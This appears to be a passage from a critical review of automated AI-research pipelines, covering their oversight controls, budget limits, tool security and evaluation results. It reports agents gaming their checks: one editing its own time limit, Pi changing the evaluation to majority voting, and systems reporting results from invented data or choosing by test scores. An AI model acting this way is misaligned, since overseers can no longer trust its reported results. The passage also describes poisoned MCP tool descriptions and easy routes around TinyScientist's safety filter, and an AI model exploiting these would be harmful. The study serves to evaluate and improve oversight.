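ResearStudio's web page shows every action, tool call and file change as it happens. The user can pause the run, rewrite the plan, correct a script or data file, type their own commands and resume. Scripts appear before they run, and the user can reject a search result before the agent relies on it. In the label-smoothing study, a user who noticed that a script was choosing the best network by its score on the test images could pause the run and correct that line. In Agent Laboratory's co-pilot mode, the user would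 have to wait until the step finished and then ask the agents to repeat it.

The pause button works by holding back all further calls to the language models. On that description, it would not stop a script that is already running or a job on a rented machine. Restoring an earlier version of a file also does not return money spent or recall data that has left the sandbox, although Yang and Weng describe every action as reversible.

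They also give the person and the agents equal authority to change anything in the workspace. This suits collaboration, but it makes the plan a bad place for limits. The planner rewrites the plan after each task, so it could change a spending limit that the user types there, just as version 1 of The AI Scientist edited the time limit in its own code. Limits on tools are firmer. By default, ResearStudio does not let the agents control a web browser, because its developers found that planners overused it, but the user can switch it on when a page requires it.

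The developers tested ResearStudio on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from details such as capitalization and punctuation. On the validation set, ResearStudio answered 70.91% of questions correctly, compared with 69.70% for A-World, an open-source competitor, and 67.36% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Its lead over A-World was only two questions out of 165, but it was wider on the separate test set, where ResearStudio scored 74.09% and A-World 63.12%.

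Two inconsistencies in the preprint make the narrow lead on the validation set less certain. Yang and Weng give 70.91% in the text but 69.70% in the results table, and the lower score would tie with A-World. They also name both o3 and o4-mini as the executor in this test.

No person intervened in any of these runs, so the scores measure task success but provide no evidence about control. They suggest that an agent can have a pause button and an editable plan and still perform well when nobody uses either. Yang and Weng write that collaboration "enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability", but runs without collaboration cannot establish this. They acknowledge in the preprint that they have not yet measured the benefit of human intervention, and they plan studies to compare completion times and corrected errors with and without it.

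They also warn that constant monitoring is mentally demanding and that users need expertise to notice subtle errors. A typical task had about 25 steps and took 20 minutes, so the user would have to judge a new step about every 48 seconds.

### Which faults a person could see

Stopping a run helps only if the person can tell that something is wrong. A study by Luo and colleagues gives some idea of how hard this is. They ran Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist without human feedback and looked for four faults: poor choice of test sets, data leakage (using test data in training), misuse of performance measures, and selective reporting.

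To study how the systems choose test sets, they offered each one 20 versions of their puzzle, graded by difficulty and labelled with meaningless codes, and asked it to pick four. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, regardless of the list's order. When the prompt included the best known score for each set, 47% of Version 2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores.

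The prompt defined two equally valid performance measures. When one of them was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the order was reversed, it usually reported both. Version 2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system chose the measure that made its results look better. The choices look arbitrary, and a reader of the paper would have no reason to question them.

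To test for leakage, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a method that used the data properly could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. Version 2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs without any leakage; in those runs it had cut down the data or made up its own. Someone who knew the limit would recognise 100% as impossible, but in ordinary research nobody knows the limit, and a perfect score may just look like a success.

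To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues ranked five finished experiments by their results on the training data and on validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between experiments. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and had each system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. But Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, and version 2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. After the reversal, version 2 chose the worst experiment in 49% of trials, which it had never done before.

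In Agent Laboratory, the mle-solver module selects an experiment within a single step. A co-pilot user who sees only the selected experiment at the next checkpoint cannot tell how many others the module rejected, or on what basis.

The researchers then measured how much more an auditor could find in the logs and code. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each one. A false alarm in the table is a sound project that the model called faulty.

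| Fault | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test sets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% | 30% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost no help. Adding the logs and code improved the results a lot, but a researcher at a checkpoint may not benefit as much, because the auditor was a language model whose prompt named the fault to look for. A person reading a log has no such hint. The researchers also inserted some faults by hand, including data leakage, which neither system had produced by itself. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the logs and code helped most with leakage.

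### Where to place the stops

More stops give a person more chances to catch an error, but each one uses some of the time that automation was meant to save. Their timing may matter more than their number. Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory chose its performance measures while planning and its test sets right after preparing the data, and did not reconsider either choice later. With GPT-4o, planning took 23 seconds and cost three cents. Correcting a bad measure at that point takes almost no time or money, but correcting it after the paper is written may mean running the experiments again.

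Three stops could therefore cover all four faults. The user would read the plan, check the data code before the experiments start, and look at every attempt, including the failures, before the writing begins. This arrangement is inferred from the results of Luo and colleagues, who did not test it with people. It would also miss harmful actions in the middle of a step, which call for a sandbox or a pause button.

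Yang and Weng hope to reduce the burden of monitoring with automatic alerts that flag possible errors for a person to review, but false alarms could be a problem. Suppose that 10 projects in 100 contain a certain fault, and that the alerts are as accurate as Luo and colleagues' auditor was when given logs and code. They would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of the alerts would be false. Users who notice this may start to ignore the alerts.

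Selective reporting may not need a human check. If the program withheld the test scores until the system had chosen an experiment, the agents could not base their choice on them.

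## TinyScientist: replaceable tools, spending limits and safety checks

Agent Laboratory and ResearStudio leave most of the checking to the user. TinyScientist adds two automatic controls, a spending limit and a filter for dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and the Allen Institute for AI, presented the toolkit at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. They thought earlier pipelines took too much technical skill to extend, and they wanted a simpler one that any researcher could use.

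### Four stages and the parts they share

TinyScientist has four stages, called Thinker, Coder, Writer and Reviewer. In each, the language model produces a first version and then revises it for several rounds, up to a fixed maximum. Yu and colleagues call this reflection.

The Thinker turns the user's request into several research ideas, each with a description, an experimental plan and a table comparing it with earlier work. The model rates each idea from 0 to 100 for novelty, feasibility and impact. The novelty prompt closely resembles the one in version 1 of The AI Scientist, so here too a badly worded search query that finds nothing counts in favour of the idea.

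The Coder writes and runs the experiment with a ready-made coding assistant such as Aider. Under its prompt, the Coder must not invent results and should use small networks and data sets that one machine can handle. If the script fails or departs from the plan, the Coder is supposed to pause and wait for a person.

The Writer drafts the paper, corrects its formatting and adds references from Semantic Scholar. One of its prompts requires the model to cite every new paper the search returned, and to add a sentence if no existing one suits the reference. This produces a long bibliography, which may include papers that had no influence on the experiment. The Reviewer then writes several reviews, revises them and combines them into one with a final score.

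All four stages use the same supporting parts. Formatters convert the input and output, so a user can supply a request as plain text and receive a conference paper as a PDF. MCPClient connects the stages to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Checker enforces the budget and looks for dangerous content.

### Seven lines of code

The toolkit's example program has seven lines. It loads the package, selects a language model, gives the user's request to the Thinker and passes the resulting idea to the Coder. The Coder returns a folder of results and reports whether the experiment succeeded. If it did, the program writes a paper and reviews it. For the label-smoothing study, the user would supply only the name of a model and the question.

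These lines run from one stage to the next without pausing for the user's approval. A programmer could add code that prints the idea and waits, but most users who want to intervene will find the web interface easier. It has a separate page for each stage, and the user clicks to move to the next. After the user enters a request, the interface returns three ideas with two tables for each. One table compares the idea with existing work. The other lists the planned model, data set, measure and comparison methods, with a reason for each choice.

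The user can edit a single cell or describe the changes they want. If the plan for the label-smoothing study named training loss as the measure, the user could replace it with accuracy on the test images before any code ran. The edit takes effect because the program copies the plan's model, data set and measure into the Coder's prompt.

The Coder may still not follow the table. Screenshots in the paper show a project on step sizes, which set how far an optimisation method moves at each step towards the lowest point of a curve. The plan listed several standard methods for comparison and defined final accuracy as the distance to the true minimum. The toolkit's automated review of the finished paper reported that the comparisons were missing and that the final accuracy was negative, which is impossible for a distance. It also found references to an unrelated framework. The review may have been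 wrong on some points, but the developers chose this project to demonstrate the interface. The Coder apparently did not pause when it departed from the plan.

### Three ways to attach a tool

A user may want to replace the pipeline's paper search with a database of medical research. How much work this takes depends on how the toolkit connects its tools.

| Connection | How it works | What must change to replace the paper search |
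|---|---|---|
| Direct call | The code for each stage contacts the search service itself | Every query, and every piece of code that reads the answers, in each stage that searches |
| Custom wrapper | The stages call one function, and that function contacts the service | The inside of that function |
| MCP | A separate program, called a server, describes its tools and answers calls in a standard format | The entry for the server in a configuration file, if a suitable server exists |

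A wrapper already saves much of the work, but it usually fits only the toolkit it was written for. An MCP server for the medical database would also work in ResearStudio or any other program that supports the protocol. The configuration is short. It typically gives either a command that starts the server on the user's computer or the web address of a remote server (Li and Gao, 2025, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*).

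MCP standardises how tools are called but not what their results mean. For example, TinyScientist's Writer needs a unique key for each reference, so a server that returned only titles would need extra code. If nobody has published a server for the database, the user also has to write one, which may take longer than changing a wrapper.

The current documentation for Yu and colleagues' TinyScientist lists 13 research tools, including searches for data sets, code and patents. One setting switches the web search between four providers. If the chosen provider is unavailable, the search fails and the toolkit does not try another. This may interrupt a run, but the user always knows which company receives the queries.

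In a table in the 2025 paper, TinyScientist is the only toolkit with every listed feature. The toolkit's developers made the table and chose the features, including editable tables and automatic diagrams, which none of the four rivals had. The results also depend on how they defined each feature. They describe a cap on the number of experiments as a way to control the budget, yet they marked version 1 of The AI Scientist, which had such a cap, as lacking budget control. But they marked it as having safety control, despite its weak isolation. The table is a useful list of features, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

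### The security cost of third-party tools

An MCP tool is easy to add because the model works out when to call it from the tool's description. That description becomes part of the model's input, even if a stranger wrote it. Li and Gao found that four popular applications that use MCP carried out the model's tool calls without independently verifying them. A misleading description could lead the model to take an action the user had not requested, even if the tool's code was harmless. By default, these applications ask the user to confirm each call, but a research pipeline that runs unattended for hours has no one to confirm them.

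Researchers have found few openly malicious descriptions so far. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public directories. Their scanner identified 833 servers with exploitable weaknesses but only 18 with suspicious descriptions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and detected no hidden instructions of the kind used in published attacks. Kraishan's scanner searched for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

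Careless configuration is much more common. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness, usually because they accepted requests without checking who sent them. This figure allows for the scanner's frequent false alarms. A manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of its findings. One person did all the checking, so the estimate is rough. If it is right, a user who picked three servers at random would have about a 21% chance of choosing at least one with a serious weakness, and a user who picked ten would have about a 55% chance.

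In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 running servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Almost 92% of the servers lacked OAuth, a standard method for granting access only to authorised users. A tool that can run commands or read private files needs this protection, though a public paper search may not.

A server may also change after the user has approved it. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed something they advertised without changing any of their identifiers. About nine in ten of these had a rewritten description, which is often harmless. But 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed them. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor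 the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so it cannot reveal a change in what a tool does.

Such changes are a problem for research even when nobody means any harm. Someone who repeats the label-smoothing study six months later may find the server gone, or connect to one with the same name and get different papers. *Exposed by Design* reports that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, although some of these may have been short trials. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of little value.

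Users cannot rely on popularity to pick safe servers, because Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. The census paper recommends that software record a server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package at installation, and warn the user if either changes. A research pipeline could save the same details with its results, which would also help others repeat the study.

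TinyScientist's Checker offers little protection here because, according to its developers, it checks the user's request and each stage's output, not the tools. Users who keep to the built-in tools avoid unknown servers, but a web search still adds untrusted text to the model's input.

### A budget that pays for checking last

TinyScientist users can set a dollar limit on spending at the start of the program. The Checker estimates what the run will cost with the chosen language model and gives each stage a share of the budget. It then adjusts the number of reflection rounds in each stage to fit that share. If the estimate was wrong and the run still exceeds the limit, the Checker ends it.

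The table illustrates this rule with invented prices and shares. Each stage's share pays for its first version, and the rest goes to reflection.

| Stage | Share of budget | Cost of first version | Cost of one reflection round | Rounds with $1.00 | Rounds with $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 20% | $0.05 | $0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| Coder | 35% | $0.14 | $0.07 | 3 | 0 |
| Writer | 25% | $0.10 | $0.05 | 3 | 0 |
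| Reviewer | 15% | $0.06 | $0.03 | 3 | 0 |
| Checker | 5% | $0.02 | $0.01 | 3 | 0 |

With a budget of $1.00, the Writer receives $0.25. The draft costs $0.10, and the remaining $0.15 pays for three rounds of revision. With a budget of $0.50, the Writer receives $0.125, and the $0.025 left after the draft is not enough for one round. The first versions cost $0.37 in total whatever the budget, so halving it in this example removes 14 of the 15 reflection rounds. The paper is still about the same length, but it has had almost none of the checking.

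The effect of losing a reflection round on quality depends on the stage. The Writer uses reflection to compare a section with a list of common errors and with the rest of the generated paper, while the Reviewer uses it to reconsider whether its criticism was accurate. According to the TinyScientist paper, the Checker's reflection also depends on the budget, so a low limit may make the safety check less thorough. An extra round would not always improve the generated paper, though. In the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, agents usually identified a serious flaw but kept the conclusion.

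The emergency stop has a similar bias, because review comes last and is therefore the stage most exposed to overspending earlier in the run. Suppose that, with the $0.50 budget, the script crashes repeatedly and coding costs $0.25 instead of $0.14. Spending reaches $0.47 by the time the paper is finished, and the review would bring it to $0.53. The Checker would end the run during the review, leaving the user with an unreviewed paper.

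Yu and colleagues say they tested the rule with different budgets and language models, but they publish no figures on how far spending exceeded the limit or how the papers changed. They call the control strict, but a rule that acts once spending has passed the limit can overshoot by at least the price of the last call. That amount is trivial for a short prompt but can matter when a long prompt goes to an expensive model.

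AI4Scientist's *nano-scientist*, another open pipeline, checks its remaining budget as it runs. It repeats its literature search until the search has met its goal or money runs low, and it saves a log of all costs at the end. Checking during the run adapts better to a bad estimate, but an early stage can use up money that a later one needs. A toolkit could avoid this by reserving enough money for the safety check and final review before the run starts, and saving elsewhere, for instance by generating one idea instead of three.

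The budget rule also mainly covers the cost of the language model. If a user connects a tool that rents graphics processors, as in the example from the first section, the rental bill needs its own limit. That limit is safest in the user's account with the rental company, where neither a bad estimate nor an agent's edit to the code can raise it.

### Scores against Agent Laboratory

Yu and colleagues compared TinyScientist with Agent Laboratory on 40 tasks to find out whether TinyScientist's simpler design produced worse papers. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Twenty tasks were machine-learning topics from an earlier study of research ideas. The other 20 were potentially unsafe biology tasks from SciSafetyBench, a collection of risky scientific requests developed by an overlapping group of researchers. GPT-4o and human annotators scored the quality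 of each paper's writing and idea from 1 to 5.

TinyScientist scored higher than Agent Laboratory or about the same in every comparison. The largest difference was 0.23 points, for the writing of the biology papers. Both toolkits scored lower on biology than on machine learning, probably because their prompts were written for machine learning.

In a separate test on machine-learning topics, the developers turned off tools such as the paper search. With the tools on, the average writing score was higher, rising from 3.93 to 4.06 in GPT-4o's ratings and from 3.80 to 3.93 in human ratings. The average score for idea quality rose from 3.78 to 3.82 in GPT-4o's ratings and from 3.68 to 3.83 in human ratings.

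These improvements are small, although the paper describes them as clear. If the test used the same 20 topics, a gain of 0.13 would require only about five papers to move up half a point each, the smallest step on the scale. The developers report no margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance. The scoring guide also favours tools because it rewards recent and relevant references, which a paper search supplies.

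Under the guide, the judge should assess only the paper's text, so a paper can score well even if its experiment is faulty or its results are invented. Earlier tests of other pipelines found such problems to be common. The comparison suggests only that, with an older model, a simpler toolkit wrote papers that looked about as good as Agent Laboratory's.

### Eighteen of twenty risky tasks

Yu and colleagues also used the 20 biology tasks to test the safety check. The Checker blocked 18 of them in the Thinker stage and later flagged the other two with warnings, which a user can ignore.

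The 90% blocking rate is imprecise because it comes from only 20 tasks. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the Checker might miss almost a third of similar requests or hardly any. The interval applies only to requests like those in the test, which came from a benchmark and were not written to get past this filter. Someone trying to avoid a block could describe the same work in more innocent terms or split it across several requests.

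The result is also hard to interpret because the developers did not report how often the Checker blocks harmless requests. A filter that rejected every request about biology would have blocked all 20 tasks and beaten the Checker on this test, but it would be useless to biologists. The paper includes one harmless example, a project on protecting patient data, which the Checker correctly classified as safe. The 20 machine-learning topics presumably passed too, since the toolkit wrote papers on them. But these are easy cases, and a proper test would use legitimate projects that resemble dangerous ones, such as research on a vaccine against a deadly virus.

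This is a practical problem for scientists. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a researcher's concern that safeguards against biological misuse also restrict work meant to prevent disease. One person's experience cannot establish how often this happens, but it suggests that users will want to remove a filter that gets in their way, and an open toolkit lets them do so.

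The developers don't explain how the two parts of the evaluation fit together. They report quality scores for TinyScientist's biology papers, but if the Checker blocked 18 of the 20 tasks, only two papers could have been finished. The scores may describe only those two papers, in which case the 0.23-point lead in biology writing means very little. Or the developers may have turned off the Checker for the quality test, which would show that the toolkit can write papers on tasks it is supposed to refuse.

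### Open to everyone, controlled by the user

Yu and colleagues want to give every researcher and developer access to automated research while "maintaining transparency and control". Whether they can do both depends on who is meant to have control.

The built-in checks can help users who want them to work. A student who has not realised that a project is dangerous will see that the Checker has blocked it, and may ask a supervisor. The person who could remove the spending limit has a reason to keep it, because they would have to pay the bill.

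A user could bypass the safety check by deleting the call to the Checker, which takes little programming skill. Editing the toolkit may not be necessary, because the seven-line program passes an idea from the Thinker to the Coder as an ordinary variable. A user could write the idea by hand and start with the Coder, skipping the stage in which the Checker made all 18 of its blocks. The Coder has its own safety filter, but only two tasks in the evaluation reached that stage, so there is little evidence of how well the filter works.

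The user can also replace the language model. The documentation explains how to connect the toolkit to a different server using two settings, with a Qwen model whose weights are public as the example. This makes the toolkit more extensible, but it also lets a user avoid commercial models whose developers might refuse a dangerous request.

The checks are therefore defaults that the user can change, so other people cannot rely on them to prevent misuse. This is due more to where the code runs than to any fault in the Checker. The same check can restrict visitors to the hosted demonstration, who cannot delete the Checker, but not people who download the package.

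Yu and colleagues acknowledge the danger of misuse in their ethics statement. In response, they point out that the toolkit marks its papers as machine-generated, has an interface for human oversight, and makes its code open to inspection. They intend it to assist researchers, not replace them, and say that nobody should publish its papers without human verification.

Users can bypass the watermark and the web interface, just as they can bypass the Checker. A watermark can prevent honest confusion about who wrote a paper, but a user who controls the program and its output files can remove it. Oversight through the web interface is optional, since the seven-line program runs without the interface.

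The argument from transparency is stronger. Because the prompts and code are public, outsiders can find weaknesses, such as the novelty rule and the missing safeguards around tools, and propose fixes. They could also count how many harmless biology projects the Checker blocks, which the developers did not test. With a closed system, they would depend on its operator to do this.

The release of TinyScientist probably adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse. When it appeared, the code of The AI Scientist had been public for more than a year, and coding agents could already run experiments without a special toolkit. A person who can remove the Checker could have used one of these instead. People with less technical skill are the most likely to gain new abilities from a seven-line program, and also the most likely to leave the default checks in place.

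## autoresearch and The Agentic Scientist: pipelines built on coding agents

TinyScientist uses a ready-made coding assistant for one of its four stages. Two projects from 2026 give nearly all the work to general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They differ in how much software surrounds the agent. autoresearch, by the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, has only three files that matter. The Agentic Scientist, from Sakana AI, adds planning, parallel search, written acceptance conditions and an audit of the finished paper.

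### One file, five minutes and one number

autoresearch improves the training script of a small language model. The file prepare.py downloads the training text and contains the code that measures results, train.py contains the network and its training procedure, and program.md contains instructions in plain English. A person writes the instructions. The agent edits train.py, where it may change anything from the design of the network to the learning rate. According to techntrek (2026), a technical blog, the agent may not touch prepare.py, install new packages or change the evaluation.

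Each training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text not used in training. A lower score is better. The measure does not depend on how a model splits text into word pieces, so it can fairly compare different designs.

In the loop Data Science Dojo describes, the agent reads the instructions and the whole script, about 630 lines, and makes a change. It starts a training run, sends the output to a log file, and reads back the score and peak memory use. If the score has improved, the agent saves the change in Git, a system that records successive versions of code. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It then tries something else. At five minutes per run, an eight-hour night allows at most 96 experiments.

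In his announcement, quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy suggests comparing how much progress different prompts and agents make. The user then experiments with the instructions given to the agent, which runs its own experiments on the network.

### Against classical search

Programs that automatically adjust the settings of a training script existed long before language models. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, and the researchers repeated every test three times with different random starting values.

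Two of the classical methods, CMA-ES and TPE, did especially well. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes it towards the settings that scored best. TPE estimates which values are typical of good runs and which are typical of bad ones, then picks new values more typical of the good runs. Both could change only 14 settings, which a program extracted from the script, and only within ranges that people chose.

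| Method | What it could change | Best score (average of three tests ± standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | – | about 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
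| Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |

When the open-weight model Qwen could change only the 14 settings, it made small adjustments close to the starting point and hardly improved the score. It did much better when it could rewrite the script, but the classical methods reached a similar result about four times faster, even without counting the time the language model spent producing its answers.

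Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even leading models do not close the gap to the best classical methods. That is too strong for Opus 4.6, whose average was only 0.0002 worse than TPE's. This difference is about a tenth of the variation between repeated tests, too small to detect with three tests of each. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The test probably also understates what autoresearch can do in normal use, because the model had no tools and had to return a complete new script in one reply.

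Centaur, the researchers' own method, had the best average. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials the language model receives the current state of the search and may replace the proposed settings. In one case, the model chose a more memory-efficient attention pattern and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware, drawing on knowledge that is not built into CMA-ES. But when the researchers raised Qwen's share of trials to 80%, the average worsened to 0.9902, almost back to the starting point. One reason may be that language models kept poor track of earlier trials. Two other methods that relied on Qwen ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though the model had access to which settings had failed.

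### What the small loop leaves uncontrolled

The ban on changing prepare.py is an instruction, so it holds only if the agent obeys it or the user blocks access to the file. A coding agent that works in the project folder can normally open all three files. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the model could return only a new train.py, so it could not edit prepare.py directly. The training script could also overwrite other files when it runs, and the agent reads the score from that script's output. Version 1 of The AI Scientist extended its own time limit under similar conditions.

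An agent can also collect false improvements without breaking any rule. Suppose it tries 100 changes that have no effect, but the score varies slightly by chance, and it keeps a change whenever the score beats every earlier one. The probability that the nth score is the best so far is 1/n, so the expected number of changes it keeps is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about four. The Git history would then record about four useless changes as improvements. Repeating each successful run with new random values would remove most of them, but would leave time for fewer experiments per night.

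A loop that optimizes one score also doesn't show why the score improved. If a user adapted autoresearch to test whether label smoothing helps a small image classifier, the agent might add smoothing, change the learning rate and widen the network. The final classifier could be much better, but the user still wouldn't know whether smoothing had helped. To find out, someone would have to compare two networks that differ only in smoothing.

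### How The Agentic Scientist sets up a task

Lange, Grillotti and colleagues cite this weakness in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) as a reason for building a larger pipeline. They argue that agents that only pursue a better score can end up as flexible tools for tuning settings. Their system, which Sakana AI published in October 2026, still searches for a high score but adds a hypothesis before each experiment and controlled comparisons afterwards.

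A project starts from a task specification, which has up to four parts:

- an initial program, which serves as the baseline
- a search evaluation program, which checks whether a new program is valid and gives it a score
- an optional final evaluation program, which tests the selected program after the search is over
- a machine-readable description of what the agents may change and how the evaluation works.

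For label smoothing, the initial program would train the classifier without smoothing. The search evaluation would measure accuracy on one set of pictures and the final evaluation on another. autoresearch lacks this final evaluation, which can show when a program has merely adapted to the first set.

Version 2 of The AI Scientist dropped the hand-written template. The Agentic Scientist again needs starting code, but agents can write it from a short research brief. One agent designs the experiment, another reviews and repairs the design, and a third writes the programs. Automatic checks then run the evaluation programs briefly, and a fourth agent judges whether they fit the brief and use separate data. Lange and colleagues say this works for simple tasks, such as packing circles into a square, but may fail on larger ones. They prepared all five tasks in their main evaluation by hand. A new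 subject can therefore still require a lot of programming, even though the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

### Contracts, rubrics and two gates

Several workers then search in parallel. Each has its own folder and best program so far, and the workers share conclusions after each research cycle. Within a cycle, one agent decides what to test and another tests it.

The ideation agent reads the task, the results of earlier attempts and the shared notes. It is not allowed to run experiments or change any program. It writes a contract with a title, a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions the work must meet. At least one condition must concern a measured result, and at least one must concern the implementation. In the label-smoothing study, the result condition might require average accuracy over five runs to rise by half a percentage point,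 and the implementation condition might require the two scripts to differ only in smoothing. The software rejects contracts with missing parts.

The separation makes it harder for an agent to invent a hypothesis after seeing the result. But it may be weaker than "read-only" suggests. The published prompt forbids the ideation agent from running any commands but also tells it to update the shared notes with a helper program. The ban on running code therefore appears to depend partly on the agent following its instructions.

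The execution agent receives the contract and the worker's best program. It writes a new version, runs the evaluation and checks the result against the rubric, repeating this until every condition passes or it reaches its evaluation limit. Under the prompt's rules, failed and repeated runs count towards that limit, so the agent cannot get extra attempts by calling them retries. But the agent also judges whether its own work meets the rubric, which a language model wrote, and must give evidence for each condition.

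Two independent checks decide what happens next. The contract is complete if every rubric condition passes. A new program replaces the worker's best one if it is valid and scores strictly higher.

| | Valid program with a higher score | No valid program with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rubric condition passes | Contract complete, new best program | Contract complete, old program stays |
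| At least one condition fails | Contract incomplete, but still a new best program | Contract incomplete, old program stays |

The bottom left cell is the risky one, because a program can violate its contract and still become the starting point for later work. At the end, the pipeline selects the best valid program across all workers for the paper. If a classifier scored higher because the agent had changed the learning rate as well as the smoothing, the rubric would record a failure but the program would advance. Independent gates have the advantage of preserving accidental improvements, but someone has to read the record of failed conditions before believing the paper's explanation.

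*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline from Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, handles such results more strictly. An auditing agent compares the code with the idea and discards any result that came from exploiting the evaluation. If the code is sound but tests something other than the planned idea, the agent rewrites the description of the idea to match the code. This keeps the record accurate, but a paper that presented the rewritten idea as the original hypothesis would mislead readers.

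### What the rubrics missed

Lange and colleagues tested how much the wording of a rubric matters, using a task that involved Error Diffusion, an unusual way to train neural networks. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the output error backwards through the network, layer by layer, to work out how each connection should change. Error Diffusion sends the output error directly to every layer, which is closer to what a brain could do.

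With a loose rubric that did not explicitly forbid backpropagation, the system produced a program that recognised 96.9% of handwritten digits but did not implement Error Diffusion. When the rubric explicitly banned backpropagation, the system implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. A third rubric with several more conditions gave 97.1% and pushed the search towards one narrow version of the method. The three figures are too close for accuracy to have revealed the first failure. The extra conditions also seem to have limited exploration, though a single best figure for each rubric is thin evidence.

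The second failure was harder to foresee. In another task, the agents had to improve the training of a language model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs, the coding agent Pi also changed the evaluation. Its program took several answers per question instead of one and reported the most common. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the most common of five independent answers is right at least 68% of the time, so the score rises even if the training is no better.

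The task description asked for a better training algorithm but did not say that the evaluation must stay fixed. No rubric condition covered this, and both gates let the programs through. The researchers found the changes only by inspecting the code by hand, and they found similar ones in some runs with Claude Code. A rubric can only test for problems its writer anticipated. For a known risk like this one, keeping the evaluation where the agents cannot alter it would be more reliable than adding another written condition.

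Codex, by contrast, followed the task instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress.

### From the best program to an audited paper

After the search, one agent compares the selected program with the initial one and proposes ablation studies of the new components. A second agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant or infeasible, or that change more than one thing. The pipeline can repeat each test with several random starting values, which would remove many of the chance improvements that a loop like autoresearch keeps. This stage would separate the effect of label smoothing from that of a new learning rate.

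The writing agent then produces a paper and a map that links each claim to the file supporting it. In every round of revision, automatic checks test the links, and an independent agent with a read-only copy of the files looks for exaggerated or contradictory claims. Failures go back to the writing agent. The runs that Fei and colleagues studied had no such check.

The writer is not allowed to produce references from memory. A separate program searches Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count and downloads the bibliographic entries, and the checks reject any citation that is not in the resulting file. This should prevent invented references, which were common in the papers that Zhang and colleagues examined, but it cannot ensure that a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The ranking also favours highly cited papers over obscure ones that may be more relevant.

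### Seventy runs with different models and agents

Lange and colleagues ran the pipeline with 14 combinations of language model and coding agent. They paired Codex and Claude Code with four models each, and the open-source agents Pi and OpenCode with three each. They tested every combination on the same five machine-learning tasks, for 70 runs in total. The automated reviewer from The AI Scientist, which is lenient and reads only the paper, scored the results.

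Newer models tended to score higher, and this trend was clearer among Claude models than GPT models. The choice of coding agent made little difference when the model stayed the same, and no agent was consistently best. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, each of the 14 agent-model combinations had only one run on each of the five tasks, so chance could account for small differences.

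The researchers also ranked the runs within each task, separately by measured performance and review score, to check whether the reviewer's scores reflected how well the programs worked. The two rankings had a correlation of r = 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no linear relationship. Performance therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the review rankings (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

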